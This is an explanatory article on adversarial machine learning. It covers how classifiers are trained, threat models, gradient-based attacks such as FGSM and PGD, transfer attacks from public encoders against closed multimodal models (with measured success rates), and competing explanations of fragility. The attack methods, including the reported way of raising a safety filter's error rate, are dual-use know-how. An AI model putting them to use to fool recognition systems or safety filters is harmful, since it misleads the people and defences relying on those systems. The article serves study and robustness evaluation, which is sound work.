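# The fragility of AI recognition systems and the attacks that exploit how they were trained

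## What does it mean for a recognition system to be fragile?

A recognition system is a trained model that assigns a label, an identity or an evaluation to an input such as a photograph, a voice recording, an email or a position on a Go board. These systems filter spam, match faces, flag malicious software and read road signs for cars. A system is fragile when it scores well on ordinary tests but fails on inputs that a person would find easy. Some of these failures happen by accident when lighting or equipment changes. Others happen because somebody looks for them, and adversarial machine learning is the study of these failures.

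### How a classifier learns from examples

Most recognition systems are classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. To build one that tells cats from dogs, a developer collects photographs and labels each one correctly. The computer represents each photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, turns that list into a score for each label by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum.

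Training means changing the weights until the scores fit the labels. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, write it as a problem of minimisation, which in averaged form is:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "cat" only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

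Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so developers lower the loss in small steps. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, which measures, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The computer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of photographs. The same arithmetic also gives a gradient for the pixels, which an attacker can use to raise the loss.

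### What test accuracy measures

A large network may reach a low loss on its training photographs and still do badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. To check for it, developers hold back some labelled examples from training and measure the share that the finished model gets right, which is called the test accuracy.

Test accuracy estimates how often a model will be right on new inputs, provided that they come from the same source as the old ones. Formally, all examples must be independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course text on the theory of neural networks, illustrates this condition with a collection of cats and dogs that also contains some toads. The toads violate the condition because they come from a different distribution, and duplicate photographs violate it because they are not independent. The text rightly calls the assumption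 reasonable for a clean, well-curated data set. After release, however, nobody curates the model's inputs, and its test score on cats and dogs doesn't measure how well it handles toads.

### Average and worst case

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of randomly drawn photographs correctly, which is good enough for many purposes. An opponent who can choose the photographs could try random ones until the classifier mislabels one, which takes about 100 attempts on average, and then submit that photograph repeatedly. From then on, the classifier is wrong on every input the opponent sends, even though its weights haven't changed and it still labels 99% of random photographs correctly.

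Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. A deliberate search may do much better, and if a capable attacker searches hard and finds no failures, chance is unlikely to cause one either. Worst-case testing is therefore useful even to developers who don't expect to be attacked.

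Trusov and colleagues object to the word "attack". They argue that because people still label the altered images correctly, a correct rule exists, and a network that departs from it is undertrained or wrongly trained. This argument is fair for photographs but less persuasive for spam and malicious software, where someone is deliberately trying to evade detection.

### From spam filters to deep networks

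Spam detectors were among the first security tools to use machine learning and therefore, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to come under attack. A typical filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight, positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocked any message whose weights added up to more than a threshold. Spammers responded by misspelling words that were common in spam and adding words that were common in legitimate mail.

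In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out that this breaks the same-source assumption because the data change in response to the filter. They treated the problem as a game. The spammer finds the lowest-cost changes that get a message through, and makes them only if the gain exceeds the cost, since an email too garbled to sell anything is worthless. The designer then builds a filter that accounts for those changes. In their experiments this filter did far better than an ordinary one, but they assumed that each side knew the other's costs, which is seldom true in practice.

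A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer has to add to get past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look *more* like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, adding 150 words or fewer was enough to get half of the blocked spam through. The more accurate filter also had more extreme weights, which suggested that it would be more vulnerable to an attacker who found the right words.

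The contest between spammers and filters went on for years. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts how spammers moved their text into attached images in 2005, how filters began to extract text from the images, and how spammers then blurred the images with noise. Meanwhile, many researchers hoped that more complicated, nonlinear models would be safer than sums of word weights. In 2013 the designers of a detector for malicious PDF files still reported that their most aggressive attack had worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they credited the model's nonlinearity. But their attack was suited to linear models, and a later one that followed the gradient succeeded. Also in 2013, Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently used gradients to produce adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. Szegedy's group showed that deep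 image networks fail under changes almost invisible to people.

### Threat models and access

The PDF episode shows why a claim of robustness needs a description of the attacker. This description, which security researchers call a threat model, states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker without limits could replace the cat with a dog.

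Some attackers are content with any wrong label, while others need a particular one. Someone who writes a malicious program wants the detector to call it harmless, and has no interest in making the detector flag harmless programs. An attacker may also want to make the system useless to its legitimate users, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists as a separate goal in its taxonomy of attacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that success rates for such different goals should not be compared directly.

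What the attacker knows depends largely on access:

- *White-box access*: the attacker can read the model's weights, and so can compute gradients directly.
- *Grey-box access*: the attacker can run the model freely but cannot read its weights.
- *Black-box access*: the attacker can only send inputs to a system that somebody else runs, and observe what comes back.

Usage of these terms varies. NIST applies "grey-box" to everything between white-box and black-box, including an attacker who knows a network's design but not its weights. "Black-box" can also suggest that an attacker knows less than they do. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an image classifier knows at least that its inputs are pixels, and that an animal classifier must have learned from pictures of animals.

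Even limited access to a filter helps an attacker a good deal. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, spammers with no access to the filter needed up to 150 added words. When they could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, 30 words were enough for the same result.

Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on keeping the model secret. They invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system, but the design of the defence does not meet these conditions. White-box tests are therefore a sensible default, even for a system whose real attackers will have only black-box access.

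### Perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

A threat model must also limit what the attacker can change. For images, the limit is usually a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to the input. Digital images commonly store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most eight, about 3% of the range. This is the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 of these numbers, and the attacker may change all of them. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual budget is 4/255.

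Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, use these budgets because the correct label should stay the same whatever the attacker does within them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever change the attacker makes within the budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon\Big]$$

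The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. With $\varepsilon=0$ the formula gives clean accuracy, and a larger $\varepsilon$ only allows more changes, so robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy. The measure takes the worst case over changes to each photograph but still averages over the test photographs, so the same-source assumption still applies to the photographs themselves.

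Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports on an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. For every test photograph that the network labels correctly, an attack finds a nearby version that it labels wrongly. Models trained to resist attack do much better. The most robust model compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

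Robust accuracy figures are nearly always estimates, and they tend to be too high. Computing the true value would require checking every permitted change, which takes too much computation even for very small networks. Croce and colleagues instead run four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the photographs that survived the earlier ones, and count those left at the end. A better attack may still break some of the survivors, so the result is an upper bound. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value. The attack also has to suit the model, or the estimate repeats the mistake made with the PDF detector. Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence and builds the attack around it.

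Testing at a single budget can also be misleading. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget, since a model that leads when nobody attacks may fall behind another once the changes get larger. They add that a real attacker has no reason to keep the change as small as possible and will use whatever the situation allows. Pixel-style budgets make no sense in some fields. For example, an attacker can change a malicious program a great deal as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that the standard budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand realistic changes.

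### Three routes to failure

Recognition can fail because an attacker alters the input of a finished model, but it can also fail when conditions change and nobody intends any harm, as with the toads. Researchers call this second case distribution shift, and they usually measure its effect by averages, such as accuracy over many kinds of blur and noise. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker, because the blur and noise are not chosen to exploit the model's mistakes. Dalvi and colleagues similarly noted that filters that update themselves as email changes over time do not allow for changes that depend on the filter.

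The remaining kind of attack depends on how the model was trained. An attacker may secretly add harmful examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning, or exploit a weakness that the training method produced, as amateurs did when they beat superhuman Go programs. A poisoned model may still score well on tests, because it can behave normally on every input except those the attacker targets.

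A single system can be vulnerable to all of these problems at once, and fixing one may worsen another. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining on recent mail was effective against words added to spam. But a filter that retrains on incoming mail gets some of its training data from spammers, and according to NIST, researchers had shown by 2008 how to poison spam filters this way.

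## How can a change too small to notice alter what a system recognises?

An attacker who has no influence over a model's training can still choose what to show it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that seemed safe at the time: a network that labels a photograph correctly will give the same label to any nearly identical photograph. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network choose a particular wrong label:

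$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $x$ is the original image, with $m$ brightness values scaled from 0 to 1, $r$ is the change and $l$ is the wrong label. The size of the change, $\|r\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each brightness value, and the last condition keeps every brightness value within the valid range. The exact minimum is too hard to find when the system is a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, and adjusted the weighting until they had a small change that produced the wrong label.

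The search succeeded for every image tested, on every network. On AlexNet, which won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two steps on the 255-step brightness scale. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in the published examples as an ostrich.

The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

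### How small changes add up

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an account of this that starts from the simplest possible model, a weighted sum of the inputs. If the score is $w\cdot x=\sum_i w_i x_i$, then adding a change $\delta$ moves it by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and to lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by

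$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is now the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight.

A tiny colour photograph might have 3,072 brightness values, which a system multiplies by weights of size 0.01 and adds up to get a score. If an attacker changes each value by 8/255, each change moves the score by only $0.01\times 8/255\approx 0.0003$, but 3,072 such changes in the same direction move it by about 0.96. If the attacker instead raises or lowers each value at random, most of the changes cancel. The remaining shift typically grows with the square root of the number of values, and that square root is about 55 here, so the score moves by about 0.017.

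Suppose a positive score means "cat", a negative score means "dog", and the model uses the usual logistic function to convert the score into a probability that the photograph shows a cat. A score of 0.5 gives a probability of 62%. The random change barely alters that probability. The aligned change lowers the score to −0.46 and the probability to 39%, so the model labels the photograph "dog", although no brightness value has changed by more than 3% of its range.

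The effect grows with image size. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so with the same weights and a limit of only 4/255 on the change to each value, the aligned change would move the score by about 24 and the random one by 0.06. A real model with that many inputs would probably have smaller weights, but this would shrink both numbers equally, so the aligned change would still move the score almost 400 times as far.

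Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the argument on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.

### One step along the gradient

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short enough distance it behaves roughly like one. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change,

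$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

This is the same sum as before with $g$ in place of $w$, so it has the same solution:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry and −1 for a negative one. Goodfellow and colleagues named this attack the fast gradient sign method. It ignores the size of each gradient entry because the budget limits each pixel value separately, and the attacker gains nothing by using less than the full budget. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label computes the loss for that label and moves against its gradient to lower it.

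The attack takes one pass of backpropagation, and in 2014 that was enough to fool most networks most of the time. When each pixel value could change by up to a quarter of its range, a network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. In the best-known example, a network classified an image as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change of 0.007 per value. Attacks have since improved so much that an ordinary network can lose all of its accuracy when each value changes by at most 8/255 of its range, as the CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy did.

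The straight-line approximation is also less accurate than it seems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced exactly where a network's output bends as the input moves along a line, and found more bends in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. This suggests that linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples. It also means that a gradient computed at the original image soon becomes inaccurate as the image changes.

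### Many small steps

The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this repeated attack, and also showed that many altered images still fool a classifier that views them through a phone camera. The version that became standard comes from Madry and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Its name is projected gradient descent, although the attacker is climbing the loss, and it works as follows:

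1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, and any value outside the valid brightness range back into it.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

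In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back in step 4:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

With a budget of 8 brightness steps, for example, a pixel value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the attack raises it from 107 to 109, the attack then lowers it to 108.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses typical settings of twenty steps, each a quarter of the budget. A pixel value can therefore move up to five times the budget, which leaves room to reverse direction when the gradient changes. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule runs the attack from three random starts and counts the model as wrong if any succeeds.

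Projected gradient descent might stop at a poor solution and miss a much better one elsewhere. To check this, Madry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at similar values of the loss, which led the researchers to argue that a model that withstands projected gradient descent should withstand any attack that relies on gradients. This was too optimistic as a guide to testing, because some defences only hide the gradient, and AutoAttack, a later combination of attacks, lowered many published scores. Projected gradient descent is still the basic tool for both attacking models and adversarial training.

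### Large models with open weights

The attack began with small classifiers but also applies to much larger models. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and produces a text answer. Its first stage, the vision encoder, turns the image into lists of numbers called features, which a language model then processes along with the question. Every step is differentiable, so an attacker who has the model's weights can compute a gradient from the wording of the answer back to the pixels.

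In December 2025, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos tested such changes on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. They took 500 images with questions from a public collection, altered the images using projected gradient descent with full access to the models' weights, and counted how often the models still answered correctly. The attack aimed for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, and the questions were left unchanged.

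| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Fox and colleagues correctly conclude that both models are vulnerable, but their claim that Llama is more robust because its accuracy fell less is doubtful. Llama's accuracy rises from 33.0% to 37.4% as the budget grows from 8/255 to 128/255, and true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the image with any other, yet LLaVA still answers half of the questions correctly. Some questions can be guessed without seeing the image, but it is more likely that an attack of 5 to 30 steps was too weak. Llama's accuracy before the attack is also suspect, since Meta reports 75.2% on the full collection and Fox and colleagues attribute most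 of the gap to their own set-up.

The accuracies in the table are therefore best read as upper limits. Fox and colleagues review earlier work that supports this. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein could choose the captions that another open model, OpenFlamingo, produced, using changes as small as 1/255. Meta found that an attack at 8/255 raised its own image safety filter's error rate on harmful content from 21% to 70%.

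The method also works on data other than pictures. A sound recording is a list of numbers too, commonly 16,000 for each second of speech, and a speech recogniser provides a gradient for each one. Trusov and colleagues name speech recognition among the affected fields, and *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) mentions a real-world attack on speech-to-text from 2016.

### Attacks without the weights

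The attacks described so far need white-box access. With only black-box access, an attacker can estimate the gradient instead. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly and compares the model's score before and after, and the difference gives one entry of the gradient. For a photograph with 3,072 values, a full estimate takes 3,073 queries, and a twenty-step attack would need more than 60,000. Practical query attacks use fewer queries by changing many values at once and accepting a rougher estimate. They get much less information if the system returns only a label. Madry and colleagues found that their best models withstood attacks of this kind considerably better than attacks that use the true gradient. A system's owner can also limit queries or watch for thousands of nearly identical images.

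The other option is transfer. The attacker builds the altered image on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are public, and then sends the image to the private system. The attacker needs full access to the surrogate but only needs the private system to accept the image.

After noticing that adversarial examples transfer between networks, Szegedy and colleagues tested how far this depends on shared training data. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained one network on each. The smallest changes that fooled the first network on every test digit caused the second to misclassify only 5.9% of the digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. The two networks shared many weak points despite having no training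 examples in common, but an attacker needed larger changes to exploit them.

The linear account offers a reason why a change built on one model can also fool a private one. The change will raise the private model's loss if it is large enough and points in broadly the same direction as that model's gradient. Two models that learn the same task well will tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that raises the loss of one probably raises the loss of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found some support for this when they tested a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples built on a deeper network. Where both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

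### From a public encoder to a private model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their leading multimodal models, and they keep most of the design of their vision encoders secret. Public encoders are still good surrogates. One of the most widely used is CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. LLaVA uses it unchanged as its first stage. A private encoder trained on similar data for a similar purpose is likely to arrange images in a similar way, even if it isn't derived from CLIP.

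The attacker exploits this by choosing a second image, say of a dog, and altering a photograph of a panda until the public encoders give it nearly the same features as the dog:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j} D\big(f_j(x+\delta),\,f_j(x_{\text{dog}})\big)$$

Here each $f_j$ is a public encoder and $D$ measures the distance between two sets of features. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described the altered panda image as a dog when the researchers uploaded it through the ordinary browser interfaces. Other cases were less clear-cut. When an image of a waterbird was altered to resemble scissors, the descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

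In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues measured how often such attacks work. They used 1,000 pairs of images and five public models as surrogates, and limited the change to each image to 16/255. Each commercial model described both the altered image and the attacker's chosen image. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In August 2026 they tested their attack and MPCAttack, a method from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026), on five recent commercial models.

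| Commercial model | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The change allowed here is four times the usual limit for ImageNet, so a careful viewer may notice a faint texture in smooth areas. The threshold for success is also fairly low. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar attack on 15 models with much the same threshold, and the average similarity on the commercial ones was only between 0.41 and 0.61. An attacker can thus often push a description towards the chosen subject, but on average the match is only partial. Many attackers, however, would be content with any wrong description, which is easier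 to get. In one test on open models, MPCAttack produced the chosen description 29.5% of the time and a wrong one 64.0% of the time.

Letting a model reason before it answers makes little difference to how often Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeds. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 44.5% of images without reasoning and 46.1% with it. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 76.8% and 74.0%. The team suggests that the attack takes effect before reasoning starts, when the encoder turns the image into features, so the model then reasons about something that isn't in the image.

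### When transfer fails

Individual attacks quickly become less effective as new models replace old ones. Fox and colleagues recount that a 2023 attack on Google's Bard also misled GPT-4V on 45% of images. When Yuan and colleagues tried the same method on 100 images in 2026, it failed every time against GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and four Claude and Gemini models. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the later test counted an attack as successful only if the model's description matched the attacker's chosen image. M-Attack's inventors reported in 2025 that it succeeded over 90% of the time against GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models, but its success rate against GPT-5.4 was 23.4%. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found the small GPT-5 models harder to fool than their GPT-4.1 counterparts.

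Newer attacks, however, have regained much of the success rate that earlier ones lost, and Jia and colleagues reached 67.2% on GPT-5.4. Newer models are also not always harder to fool. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) worked on 69.2% of images against Claude 4.6 and on 76.5% against its successor, Claude 4.7. A low success rate for an older attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

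The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of surrogates. When Yuan and colleagues used one public encoder instead of three, the success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on the Gemini model and 23% on the Claude model. An image built on one encoder exploits features peculiar to that encoder, which don't help against any other. Having to fool several at once pushes the attack towards weaknesses they share, which a private model is more likely to have too.

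Some models also resist these attacks for unknown reasons. Google's open model Gemma 3 described the attacker's chosen image only 28.0% of the time, compared with 57% to 87% for the other five open models in the same test. Even 28% may overstate the attack's success, because older methods that scored 2% or less on the other open models scored 9% to 16% on Gemma 3. Some of the apparent successes may come from vague descriptions that the judge happened to rate as similar.

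## Why does ordinary training produce such fragile recognition?

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training photographs, and that average doesn't depend on how the network labels slightly altered versions of them. Adversarial training can find much more robust networks by training on attacked images generated afresh as the network learns. Researchers still dispute why ordinary training reliably produces fragile ones. They have blamed the networks' near-linear behaviour, a shortage of data, predictive patterns that people don't use, and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right.

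### Directions that training leaves free

According to the near-linear account, a network adds up thousands of tiny changes to its input, so an attacker who aligns them can change the score greatly. The best evidence for this is that a single step along the gradient fools most ordinary networks. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks with many steps work much better, which would be odd if networks were close to linear over the distances that matter. The account also does not explain why training settles on weights that are so easy to exploit, since a weighted sum with better-chosen weights would be just as linear and harder to fool.

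Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that recognition is fragile because the boundary between two classes can tilt until it passes very close to the training images, in directions along which those images hardly vary. The tilt barely lowers test accuracy, because ordinary images seldom differ in those directions.

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network on the enlarged images. Because the inserted pixels never varied during training, the loss didn't penalise sensitivity to them. A projected gradient descent attack at 8/255 then cut the network's accuracy from 95.63% to zero. The same type of network, trained on plain images, scored only 0.07% under the same attack. When the team reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after the attack,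 accuracy on the enlarged images returned to 88.11%, so the attack had worked mostly through pixels that carried no information. The reset is not a real defence, because an attacker who knew about it could alter only the original pixels.

### Too few examples

Another possibility is that robust recognition is learnable but takes more examples than developers have. In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in a simple model where each class is a Gaussian cloud of points, the number of examples needed for robust classification grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Ordinary classification needs far fewer. At that rate, moving from a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values to a photograph with 150,528 would raise the robust requirement about sevenfold.

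Experiments partly support this, since adding computer-generated images to the training set makes adversarial training more effective. But photographs don't follow simple Gaussian distributions, and more data doesn't help much if the training method doesn't optimize for robustness. CLIP, for example, is still vulnerable despite its huge training set.

Overfitting could also cause fragility. With too little data, a network might learn chance quirks of its training photographs, which attackers could then exploit. If so, the patterns that attacks exploit should be useless for recognising new photographs, and researchers have tested this directly.

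### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

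$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. For example, suppose photographs of cats contain a faint, fixed pattern that raises some brightness values by 0.02 of the range and lowers the others by 0.02, while photographs of dogs contain the reverse. Each value also varies at random by about 0.2, so a person sees no pattern. A network can compare all 3,072 values with the pattern and average the results, which shrinks the random variation to about $0.2/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.004$. The average is close to +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, so the network can identify the animal almost every time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031,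 can shift every value against the pattern and turn a cat's average from +0.02 to −0.011.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seem to have the wrong label:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every photograph of one class to the same other class.
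3. They altered the photograph slightly until the network assigned it to the target class. To a person it still showed the original object.
4. They relabelled the altered photograph with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and their new labels alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered test photographs with the correct labels.

A person would learn nonsense from this collection, in which a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" and a picture of a ship "frog". The new networks still did well on the ordinary test. The team repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet.

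| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is more striking, despite its lower accuracy. Under that rule, visible shapes predict the new label, so a network that relied on dog shapes would learn to call every dog a cat and would mislabel every dog in the test. Only the small change made by the attack pointed to the right answer. That change must therefore have contained patterns that help to recognise real photographs, which rules out overfitting as the whole explanation.

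Ilyas and colleagues also studied transfer by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these images, as one would expect if separately trained networks pick up the same fragile features.

Several research groups published comments on the work in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the dispute, even initially sceptical groups eventually replicated and extended the findings. One commentator, Gabriel Goh, showed that when the targets are random, some information about visible shapes leaks into the altered images and accounts for a little of the test accuracy. This objection is weaker against the fixed-rule version, where visible shapes lead to wrong answers.

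### Bugs as well as features

The experiment shows that attacks can exploit useful features, but not that all attacks do. Preetum Nakkiran, another of the commentators, built adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on these examples learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments. Training on standard adversarial examples gave 62.0% test accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with a fixed rule, roughly what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Training on examples built not to transfer gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. The team calls the examples built not to transfer adversarial bugs, because they exploit blind spots of one network.

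To measure how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They compared the copies' average output on the original image with their average output on the altered one. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, so the alteration was a bug, while a score of 1 means the output changed as much as it would between real photographs of two different classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

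| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

At the standard budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on an ordinary network changes something that the other copies also respond to. Bugs matter mainly when the attacker can change very little. But the method probably undercounts bugs, because it counts anything that all the copies share as a feature of the data, and networks of the same design might share a flaw that comes from the design.

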